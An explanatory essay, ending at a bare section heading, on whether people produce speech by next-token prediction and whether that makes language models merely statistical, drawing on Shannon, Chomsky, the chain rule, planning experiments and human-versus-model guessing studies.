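# Is Human Speech Next-Token Prediction, and Are Language Models Therefore Merely Statistical?

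## Next-token prediction and the argument that people do it too

Next-token prediction is the task of assigning a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mostly by practising this task on enormous amounts of text, and they write by repeating it. Critics often argue that because these programs "just predict the next word", there can be no thought or understanding behind their output. A common reply is that people also produce one word after another, with no idea how the words arrive, so the description cannot count against the programs unless it also counts against people.

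That exchange raises two questions. The first is factual, whether people produce language by predicting the next word. The second is conceptual, whether being a next-word predictor would rule out understanding or intelligence in a person or a machine. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, since someone could deny that people speak this way and still think it a bad argument to dismiss language models as next-word predictors. Both questions require a clear picture of what a language model does.

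### From a context to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, while words in other languages tend to split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), gives a German example from the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, in which 12 words become 27 tokens.

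The text so far is the context. The model passes its tokens through a neural network, which can be treated here as a very long calculation with billions of adjustable constants, called weights. The calculation produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are all positive and sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

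These probabilities are the whole prediction, and a separate step selects one token. Always taking the most likely token produces generic prose that tends to repeat itself, so the program usually draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. *All* is drawn 44% of the time. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities by dividing the scores before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *all* rises to 0.59, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. If the program draws *all*, it adds the word to the end of the context and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all". It repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end. Systems that write this way, with each item depending on those already produced, are called autoregressive.

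Any single reply is therefore one sample from many possible ones. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) lists confusing the learned probabilities with a particular sample as one of the common mistakes about these systems. For instance, bland output often results from a low temperature or cautious instructions, so it is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

### What the training loss rewards

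The weights come from pretraining, which goes through real text one position at a time. At each position the model receives all the preceding tokens and outputs its probabilities, and the training program looks up the probability that went to the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability. Adding up the positions gives the loss for the text:

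loss = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …]

The vertical bar means "given". In practice, training programs average the per-token losses instead of summing them, which doesn't change which of two models does better on the same text. After each batch of text, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling." and suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns these probabilities as it goes along:

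| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| boiling | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 11.51, or about 2.30 per token. Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence, 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The negative logarithm of that is also 11.51, so the loss is another way of writing the sentence's probability.

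More than half of the loss comes from *kettle*, and no amount of training would remove most of it, because no one could tell from "The" that a kettle is coming. A model that had learned more about kettles might give *boiling* a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.4, which would cut the loss by 0.69. Giving it 0.004 instead would add 4.61. Training favours whatever raises the probability of the words people actually wrote, and that can be almost anything. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include a sentence that requires arithmetic ("The square root of 4 is"), one that requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and one, "The professor said that", where the model learns a stereotype from the expected *he*. The formula contains no term for truth, grammar or meaning, and it doesn't restrict how the network computes its probabilities.

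During pretraining, the context is always the real text, even where the model's own prediction was wrong. When the finished model writes, the context increasingly consists of its own output, including any mistakes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses that these are different kinds of next-token prediction, and arguments about one do not automatically apply to the other.

Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good responses, then with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a checker can verify. This changes the weights set in pretraining, so the assistant's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how a web text would continue, though it still generates its output one token at a time.

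### The parity argument

Stated in full, the reply to the dismissal goes like this:

1. Language models generate text by next-token prediction: each token comes from a calculation on the tokens before it.
2. People also produce words one after another, each from what came before.
3. Neither process is visible to its owner. Speakers cannot watch their next word being selected, and a model has no view of its own arithmetic.
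4. So "it is just next-token prediction" cannot separate the models from people.

The comparison goes by the name of the parity argument here because it claims equal standing for the two cases.

Step 2 is the weak one. Speech comes out in sequence because a mouth can make only one sound at a time, and that alone is not evidence that prediction produces it. "What came before" is also a broad phrase. For a model it means the context, while for someone talking at dinner it includes the last few words, the listener's face, the soup getting cold, and perhaps a message, which in speech research means what a speaker intends to convey before putting it into words. If speakers have the message first and then find words for it, "each from what came before" is true of them, but in a sense that has little to do with next-token prediction.

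Step 3 is meant to answer the objection that people know they are doing something other than next-token prediction because they know what they mean when they talk. If speakers cannot observe how they find their words, this testimony is much weaker evidence, and so is a speaker's report that words simply pop up one after another.

Even if every step of the argument is granted, it shows only that the dismissal fails, because the phrase "next-token prediction" does not by itself show that models lack something people have. The argument falls far short of showing that models understand language as people do. A pianist and a player piano both sound one note after another, and a listener in the next room cannot see how either does it. "It just plays one note after another" is therefore a poor account of what the player piano lacks, but this similarity does not make the player piano a musician.

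The modest conclusion may not depend on a comparison with people. If predicting tokens is compatible with understanding, language models can't be dismissed just for predicting tokens, however human speech works.

### Where the argument comes from

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a post about OpenAI's model GPT-2, the blogger Scott Alexander gave readers the line "I'm going to the restaurant to get a bite to ___" and remarked that they had probably filled the gap before they consciously noticed a question. He added that it would be an exaggeration to say this is all the brain does. The example works well for finishing a sentence that somebody else began, but it is weaker evidence about sentences that people start because they have something to say.

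The best-known version of the argument is a joke by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" on 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, where it describes a system that stitches word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. Weil (2023) reports Bender's answer in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of her in *New York* magazine. Bender says people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match what the models can do.

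Altman's line also changes the subject slightly. Calling a model a parrot is a claim about meaning, while calling it a next-token predictor is a claim about what the program does. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that neither claim obviously entails the other. A mechanism that predicts words might, in principle, use their meanings to do so, and parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

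Bender's complaint has some basis in the logic of the argument. If people and models do the same thing, one may conclude either that models are more than critics thought or that people are less than they thought, and the similarity alone doesn't settle which. The economist Robin Hanson partly drew the second conclusion in *Better Babblers*, an essay that also predates ChatGPT. Hanson describes writing as choosing each next word by how well it correlates with the words so far. Drawing on eighteen years of grading, Hanson reports that the median student seems to have learned mostly which words go together, and that most students miss exam questions where the deeper answer differs from the one that sounds right. Hanson calls such talk "babbling" and finds it in polite conversation and inspirational lectures too. But the essay does not say that all human talk is babbling. It contrasts babbling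 with knowledge that has a deep structure, and the exam questions only work as a test because some students have that knowledge. Hanson's evidence is a professor's impression, with no measurements, and it supports a claim about some people some of the time.

Daniel Miessler's version of the argument rests almost entirely on people not knowing how their own minds produce understanding. *The Chinese Room Problem With the 'LLMs only predict the next token'* (Miessler, 2025) takes up the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters and produces the right output without understanding any of it. Miessler answers that a fluent speaker is in no better position, because the speaker takes in the characters and grasps their meaning without knowing how. "Our brains are Chinese rooms," he writes. He proposes testing whether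 something can reason by defining reasoning, setting problems that require it and seeing whether the thing solves them. In his view, materialists who insist that people are fundamentally different still have to show why, since they don't know how either brains or the models reason.

Miessler's comparison is looser than it first appears. He answers "LLMs are just predicting the next token" by saying that a brain is nothing but neurons that find patterns and generate output, which doesn't mention tokens or prediction. Both descriptions are unflattering, and both are given at a level where thought would not show up even if it were there. That similarity is enough to support the modest conclusion, but not a stronger one, because ignorance about two mechanisms is no reason to think them alike. The ignorance is also only partial, since neuroscientists record from the brains of people listening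 and speaking, and engineers can read and alter any number inside a model.

The output test is the better part of the essay, but it makes the comparison with brains unnecessary. If a system reasons whenever it solves problems that require reasoning, we can tell whether it reasons without knowing whether people are Chinese rooms.

### Four things the phrase can mean

People still disagree partly because "is a next-token predictor" can describe the form of a system's output, the objective used to train it, the mechanism inside it, or the aim of the system as a whole. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a clear proponent of the next-token view, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about language models, but adds that it is sufficient for solving reasoning problems the model has not seen before. Both remarks can be true, because the first is about how the model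 outputs text and the second is about what producing that text requires.

"Next-token prediction" correctly describes how the language models in common use produce output, except for some designs that generate several tokens at once or in another order. People also produce speech in sequence, so the comparison holds in this respect, though the similarity is a fairly weak one. Whether producing one word at a time limits what a system can express is a question for probability theory.

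"Next-token prediction" describes how base models are trained but only part of how assistants are trained, as the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out in reply to the critic Tyler Austin Harper. The human counterpart would be predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander calls people next-sense-datum predictors based on this theory. Word-guessing experiments, recordings from listeners' brains and studies of language learning all provide evidence about how close the similarity is, but they mainly concern listening and learning rather than speaking. Someone who learned a language by predicting what others would say might still speak it in some other way.

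The phrase "next-token prediction" gives almost no information about mechanism. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. The fact that both predict tokens does not explain why the first can list the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot say how to whisk an egg. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "pretraining minimised next-token error" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason". The inference treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does. Finding out how a model works requires grammar tests and, better, experiments that alter its internal states and observe how its output changes. Researchers can look for latent planning, in which an internal representation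 of a later word shapes the words leading up to it. The evidence about people comes from hesitations, slips of the tongue and measurements of planning scope, which is how much of an utterance a speaker has ready before starting. The parity argument's boldest factual claim is about mechanism, and the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz defends a full theory of human language as autoregressive.

People ask for the salt because they want it, not to predict the word *salt*. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that language models are also for more than prediction. Developers have gone on optimising them in post-training to answer questions and give advice, so that is now part of their function. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers added colours and moulds and kept developing it for play. WD-40 began as a water displacer and on their account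 remains one, even though many people lubricate hinges with it, because the company never reworked the formula for that use. The argument assumes that a thing's function comes from its design history, which not everyone will accept, and it does not apply to a base model that has had no further training. The software around a model also matters. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Each call to the model still predicts tokens, but some of those tokens are now database queries, and the results are added to the context. To judge how far a deployed assistant has aims of its own, beyond continuing a text, we need to look at what reward training does to it and how it behaves when it has a task to finish.

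## What the mathematics of prediction implies

In one sense people certainly are next-word predictors, and it takes no evidence about people to show it. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of any sequence of words into a product of next-word probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(w₂ | w₁) is P(w₁, w₂) divided by P(w₁), so multiplying it by P(w₁) gives P(w₁, w₂), and the same step works for every later word. The rule holds wherever the words come from. If each remark a woman might make on sitting down in a café has some probability, those probabilities determine how likely each next word is after the words she has already said. A program that drew one word at a time from these next-word distributions would produce each remark with the same probability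 as she would. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* states that for every distribution over sequences, there is a next-token predictor that reproduces it.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) described a source of text as choosing one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices. He gave written English, German and Chinese as examples.

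But the chain rule works just as well backwards. P(w₁, w₂) also equals P(w₂) × P(w₁ | w₂), so the woman in the café is a previous-word predictor too, yet nobody concludes that she composes her sentences from the end. Both descriptions are true of her output, but we can't infer from either how she produces it.

### Tea or espresso

Suppose a woman decides what to drink before she speaks, choosing tea with probability 0.7 and espresso with probability 0.3, and then says "a tea" or "an espresso". A device next to her has no information about drinks beyond the two nouns. It draws "a" with probability 0.7 or "an" with probability 0.3, and then adds the noun that goes with the article.

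| Order | Speaker | Device |
|---|---|---|
| "a tea" | picks tea (0.7) × says "a tea" (1) = 0.7 | draws "a" (0.7) × adds "tea" (1) = 0.7 |
| "an espresso" | picks espresso (0.3) × says "an espresso" (1) = 0.3 | draws "an" (0.3) × adds "espresso" (1) = 0.3 |
| "a espresso" or "an tea" | 0 | 0 |

The speaker chooses a drink and then the article that fits it, while the device chooses the article first and then a drink to match. Their outputs are statistically identical, so no one could tell from a million recorded orders which of them was planning. Shannon used the same equivalence in defining entropy, his measure of uncertainty. A choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be split into an even choice between the first option and the other two, followed half the time by a choice between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, without changing the final probabilities.

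Other kinds of evidence can distinguish the speaker from the device. If the café runs out of espresso and the speaker hears about it before she orders, she will always say "a tea". If we delete "espresso" from the device's list of nouns, it will still produce "an" in three orders out of ten, but with no noun to follow it. Some experiments on planning in language models make similar changes inside the model.

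The example also shows that producing one token at a time is no evidence that a program improvises, although critics of language models often make that inference. The program could have picked the drink before it chose the article.

### One format, several mechanisms

Shannon made his samples of imitation English with books. To imitate English word by word, one opens a book at random and copies down a word, turns to another page, reads until the same word comes up, and copies down the word after it. Repeating this gives text in which every neighbouring pair of words is plausible. One of Shannon's samples contains the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he thought not at all unreasonable. The procedure uses nothing except which words follow which. Shannon went no further than pairs of words because the labour would have been enormous. (In 1951 he published a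 different experiment, in which people guessed the next letter of a text.)

With unlimited storage, one could instead keep a table with a row for every possible context and a probability for every next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table for 20-token contexts would need 50,000²⁰ rows, or about 10⁹⁴, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For contexts of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, the number of rows would have 4,699 digits. The philosopher Ned Block based a thought experiment about intelligence on a similar table.

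A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, could produce exactly the same outputs as such a table. But even a trillion weights is far fewer than one per context, so the network has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of different contexts, including ones no one has written before. A transformer therefore can't work like the giant table, but it could still work in many other ways, from crude word association to something much more like the speaker's choice of a drink.

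*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* lists diffusion models among the alternatives to next-token prediction. A text-diffusion model typically starts with noise or blanks across a whole passage and revises many positions at once, over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. The chain rule applies to its finished text as well. So if the chain rule makes people next-word predictors, it also makes text-diffusion models next-word predictors, even though they can fill in the end of a sentence before the beginning.

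### Chomsky's case against statistical models

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky argued against models like Shannon's. The book began as notes for undergraduate classes (Lightfoot 2002), and the students needed an introduction to devices that generate strings of words.

One of Chomsky's two objections concerns memory. A finite-state process has a fixed number of internal states, and its next word depends only on its current state. In Shannon's word-pair model, the state is the last word. In *Three Models for the Description of Language*, Chomsky found that no process of this kind can serve as a grammar of English, and that counting longer runs of words does not bring it closer. The difficulty is nesting. In "If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we walk", the *either* and *or* sit between the *if* and its *then*. English grammar sets no limit on the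 depth of such nesting, so a device with a fixed number of states will eventually lose track of which pairs are unfinished. This result applies to an idealised English, however, and real speakers, whose brains are also finite, give up after a few levels.

The other objection is about probability itself, and it comes with the best-known example in linguistics:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
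- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse, nor any part of either string, had ever occurred in English. He argued that any statistical model would therefore have to reject both as equally remote from the language. Yet English speakers read the first with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it easily, while they read the second like a list of unrelated words. Similarly, a speaker who has never come across "whale" or "of" after "I saw a fragile" still knows immediately which one is grammatical.

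Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out the hidden assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training text. This is true if the model's probabilities are just the frequencies in that text. But statisticians already had methods that set aside some probability for unseen events, including one by Turing and Good that was in print by 1953.

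Pereira also ran the test. His model sorts words into 16 hidden classes and predicts each word from the one before it by way of the classes:

P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes c of P(next word | c) × P(c | previous word)

The classes let the model apply what it learned from one pair of words to another. Its training text may never contain "green ideas", but it contains many words that behave like "green" in front of many words that behave like "ideas". The classes also reduce storage. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while the class model needs about 1.6 million. The model was given no definition of an adjective, but after training on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. Sprouse and colleagues (2018) also concede that the original is more probable, by a factor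 of about 38 in their count of three-word sequences.

So Chomsky was wrong about "any statistical model", at least for his own example. Pereira rightly doesn't take this very far, because a model that uses only the previous word can't match an *either* with an *or* six words later. Being grammatical is also still different from being probable. Each additional word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so a long grammatical sentence is usually less probable than a short ungrammatical one. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig agrees that a Markov model of word probabilities can't capture all of language, but he objects that Chomsky dismisses every probabilistic model because of the shortcomings of one old kind.

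Calling a system "merely statistical" reveals very little about what is inside it. Copying words out of books is a statistical method, and so is using a model with hidden classes or hidden sentence structure that nobody could read directly off the text.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Many mechanisms share the format, but perhaps only some of them can predict well. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made this argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel asked whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever surpass human performance, and Sutskever thought it could. In Metacast's transcript, he argues that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of the token". He grants that this is statistics, but says that compressing the statistics requires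 working out what in the world creates them, which for text includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

Arithmetic shows why learning the process that produced a text can help a model predict it. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model could store the sum of every pair, or it could learn to add, which takes far less storage and also works for pairs missing from the training text. A model with limited storage therefore gains a lot by learning to add, which is also how the people who wrote the sums got their answers.

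But the argument doesn't work as a proof. The device in the café predicts the speaker's words as well as anything could, yet it contains no preference or decision. Perfect prediction determines the probabilities of the words but not the process that generates them. A weaker claim is that a *compact* predictor of varied text will tend to model whatever produced the text. The café example doesn't seem to contradict this, but the claim depends on what training happens to produce, so mathematics alone can't establish it.

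How well a model must predict is also an open question. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are fairly ordinary, so a model can lower it a lot while still failing on the few words that depend on, say, a character's secret motive. Sutskever himself told Patel that the method would go very far, but that artificial general intelligence would quite likely take a somewhat different form.

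### What next-token predictors can compute

Writing one token at a time hardly limits, in principle, what a system can work out. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. The predictor can be linear, meaning it scores each candidate token by a weighted sum over the tokens so far.

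This is surprising because linear predictors are normally so weak. They can't even compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits x and y is 1. No single weighted sum with a cut-off gets all four cases right. But if the predictor may write down one intermediate token, m, and read it back, two sums are enough:

1. Write m = 1 if x + y is at least 2, and otherwise m = 0.
2. Write the answer 1 if x + y − 2m is at least 1, and otherwise 0.

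When both bits are 1, m is 1, the second sum is 0 and the answer is 0. When only one bit is 1, m is 0, the second sum is 1 and the answer is 1. Longer computations work the same way, with more intermediate tokens. Malach also trained a simple network to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. The network lacked the attention mechanism that transformers use to draw on earlier tokens. Its training examples included each step of the multiplication, and it got 96.9% of the products exactly right.

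The training texts have to include the intermediate steps, and people usually leave most of those out. The theorem shows that suitable texts exist, but it doesn't show that the internet is made up of them.

A common opposing argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* argues that this problem arises only when running the model. If the model predicts each step accurately, a program that checks the model's output and backtracks after an error could still recover a good plan.

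### A planning task that training fails to teach

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, who wrote the paper, were more worried that training might never produce an accurate predictor. Their test amounts to finding a route on a simple bus map. Several lines run out from a central station and never meet again. The model gets a shuffled list of the links between neighbouring stops, along with the names of the station and one terminus, and has to write out the route from the station to that terminus. The easy way is to start at the terminus, trace the line back to the station and reverse the result.

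Standard training instead teaches the model a shortcut. At each position the model sees the correct route so far, so it can find the next stop by looking up the one link that leads onward from the last stop. This works everywhere except at the first stop after the station, where several links lead outward. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first stop can still teach it to trace the line backwards. That is too little to learn from, because the answer is right only when every backward step is right.

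In their experiments, the models picked the first stop more or less at random. With five lines, they found the right route about one time in five, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. When the researchers put a wrong first stop into the context, the models nearly always followed that line to its end. The same kinds of model learned the task when they had to write the route backwards. The chain rule guarantees that a perfect left-to-right predictor exists for this task, but ordinary training didn't find it. This result is compatible with Malach's theorem, because the backward route is the sort of intermediate step that the training text leaves out.

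It is unclear whether this failure extends to planning in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that it might affect story-writing, where an author has to settle the backstory before setting up the conflict it will later help resolve, but they did not test this. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that the task is unusually fragile. Small changes, such as sometimes asking for a route to a stop partway along the line or mixing maps of different sizes, made it learnable with standard next-token training because they gave the model practice on shorter pieces of the problem. However, none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the maps grew, and the largest map had only five lines.

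Plain next-token training still fails on the original version. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that it did poorly on all four map sizes tested, while a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved the hardest size perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% success for a model that also learned to predict its own next internal state.

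In a follow-up, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had the model memorise one huge map, link by link, instead of showing it a new map each time. They also trained it to find routes on some of the lines. The model could then pick the right first stop on lines whose full routes were not in its training data, with up to 100% accuracy, on maps of up to 50,000 stops.

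A plain list of neighbouring stops would make this very hard, because the model would have to look up one link after another without writing anything down. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model had instead given each stop a position in an abstract space, with stops on the same line close together even if they had never appeared together in training. The model formed such a map even when it trained only on single links. On small examples, it ended up with the map even though the map took about 100 training steps to learn and the plain list took two.

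Sutskever's argument would lead us to expect a result like this, since the model learned the layout of the whole network from scattered pairs of stops. But the plain list would have fitted those pairs just as well. The researchers had to look at the numbers inside the model to find out whether it had learned the list or the map, and they still can't fully explain why it learned the map.

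## How people and models compare at guessing the next word

People can attempt the task that language models train on, and researchers measured how well they do it long before language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon (1951) had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. The subject learned the correct letter after each guess. In one passage, the subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

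Shannon's explanation was that anyone who speaks a language has, "implicitly, an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". Having this knowledge is different from using it to speak, so his explanation differs from the parity argument, though the two sound similar. Shannon also had the subject guess backwards, working out which letter came before a known stretch of text. This felt much harder, yet correct first guesses fell only from 70 to 66 out of 101. Nobody talks backwards, so being good at this sort of guessing is weak evidence about how people produce sentences.

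Shannon mainly wanted to measure how predictable English is, so he had the subject guess each letter until they got it right, and recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, 79 took one guess and only eight took more than five. The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who would make the same guesses could use the numbers to recover the text. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the uncertainty in the numbers.

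The scores also give a lower bound on the entropy. Suppose someone guesses 75% of letters on the first try and the rest on the second. Every letter might be a 75–25 choice between two candidates, which comes to 0.81 bits per letter, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Or half the letters might be certain and the other half coin tosses, which comes to only 0.5 bits per letter. Both cases would produce the same scores, so Shannon could only give a range. When the subject knew the previous 100 letters, 80 of 100 first guesses were right, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, it would be about 4.75 bits.

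*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports results from the same game with four small open models. A model gives a probability for every option, so the researchers didn't need to count guesses. With 100 characters of context, the models' results fell within Shannon's range. The models kept improving slowly up to about 10,000 characters, or several pages of text, whereas Shannon thought predictability levelled off at around 100 letters.

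### Sixty people against GPT-3

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues compared people and models directly in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), using passages from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. On a website, they saw a text one token at a time and guessed the most likely next token. This is harder than guessing letters because most tokens are whole words or the beginnings of words, and Shannon's subject also struggled at the beginnings of words.

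Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. On the same text, GPT-3 got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, did better than all sixty people. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Goldstein and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 was better than people at guessing the next word of a podcast transcript, though by a smaller margin.

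Some of the gap arose because people don't naturally think in GPT-2's word fragments. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that were complete words, the gap became much smaller. However, this also removed many rare names, which models are better at guessing because they have read so much. It's unclear how much of the change came from removing fragments and how much from removing names.

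A model's training loss depends on the probability it gives the actual next token, whether or not that token was its top choice, so the percentage of correct guesses also doesn't quite measure what models are trained to do. People can't assign probabilities by hand to 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues designed a second game. Players saw the start of a text and two candidates for the next token, the actual token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They then chose one of 11 percentages for how likely the first candidate was to be the actual token.

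These comparisons are enough to calculate a player's probability for the real next word. Suppose that word is *chair*, and the player thinks *sofa* is twice as likely as *chair* and *floor* half as likely. If those were the only three options, the player's probability for *chair* would be 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. With a full vocabulary the sum has 50,000 terms, so the researchers estimated it from a sample of likely alternatives. They then calculated the players' perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 20 equals the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

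The 54 players in this game did worse than GPT-2 small, but the method is rough. It assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, and some players found the scoring hard to understand. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first reported the experiments, notes that the result was too high to fit Shannon's range, which works out at a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. One likely reason is that people are bad at putting numbers on their confidence. Shannon only needed the order of his subject's guesses, so it didn't matter if the subject felt 99% sure of a guess that was 80% likely to be right. In the perplexity game, such overconfidence makes the score worse. The first game is therefore better evidence that the models were ahead.

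These models are now old. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) shows a falling curve for Anthropic's models too. OpenAI's figures are for its own computer code, so they can't be compared with the human scores on web pages. But GPT-3 got nearly twice as many tokens right as the players did, and its successors predict much better, so the gap has almost certainly grown.

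### Worse at predicting, better at writing

GPT-2 could predict text better than people could, yet people wrote much more coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that the two tasks require different things. Someone writing to thank an aunt for a scarf needs only one reasonable wording. A predictor has to assign probabilities to all the ways the letter might continue, and do the same for football reports and spam. Its predictions improve if it learns whether a particular writer prefers "begin" or "start", even though either word would do in the letter.

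This result counts against the claim that people write by running a general-purpose next-token predictor. If they did, we would expect worse predictors to be worse writers. Writing well seems to depend on something the guessing game doesn't measure, probably having something to say. The result doesn't rule out a narrower predictor that is good only at continuing a person's own sentences, since nobody in the experiment had to predict their own writing.

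The players' results also count against the idea that people are optimised for next-word prediction. If learning or evolution had shaped the brain mainly for this task, it would be odd for every player to lose to a model as small as GPT-Neo-125M. But the model was trained on vastly more text, and the players had only a few hours to get used to an unfamiliar game, so the result doesn't refute predictive coding. A brain could be excellent at predicting sights and sounds and still be mediocre at guessing the next fragment of a stranger's blog post.

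### What reading times measure

To find out whether readers anticipate words without being asked to guess them, researchers time how long they spend on each one. In self-paced reading, the reader presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking studies, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word.

The usual measure of a word's predictability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability in context, which is also a model's loss on that word. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The time people take to read a word rises roughly linearly with its surprisal, so a drop in probability from 1/200 to 1/400 adds about as much time as a drop from 1/2 to 1/4.

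Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe the older method of estimating a word's probability, in which people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence and researchers count the answers. This works for common answers, but finding out whether *banana* or *cassowary* is more likely after "I purchased a" could take millions of volunteers. A language model gives a probability for both words immediately.

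To test a model, researchers first estimate reading times from simple facts such as each word's length and frequency. They then add the model's surprisal and see how much the estimates improve. In the early studies, models that predicted text better also gave better estimates of reading times. If that had continued, it would have been good evidence that readers and models were converging on the same predictions.

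From around 2022, studies of larger models found the opposite. Oh and Linzen reproduced both patterns with models of many sizes and amounts of training, using self-paced reading times for stories and articles and eye-tracking data for newspaper editorials. As the models got better at predicting words, their fit to human reading times improved up to a point and then got worse. The stronger models gave high probabilities to words that still slowed people down.

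Reading times show that people are sensitive to how predictable a word is, but they show less clearly whether the mental work happens before or after people see the word. A reader may slow down at an unexpected word because they had predicted a different one, or because the word is harder to fit into the sentence once they have read it.

### Too much memory

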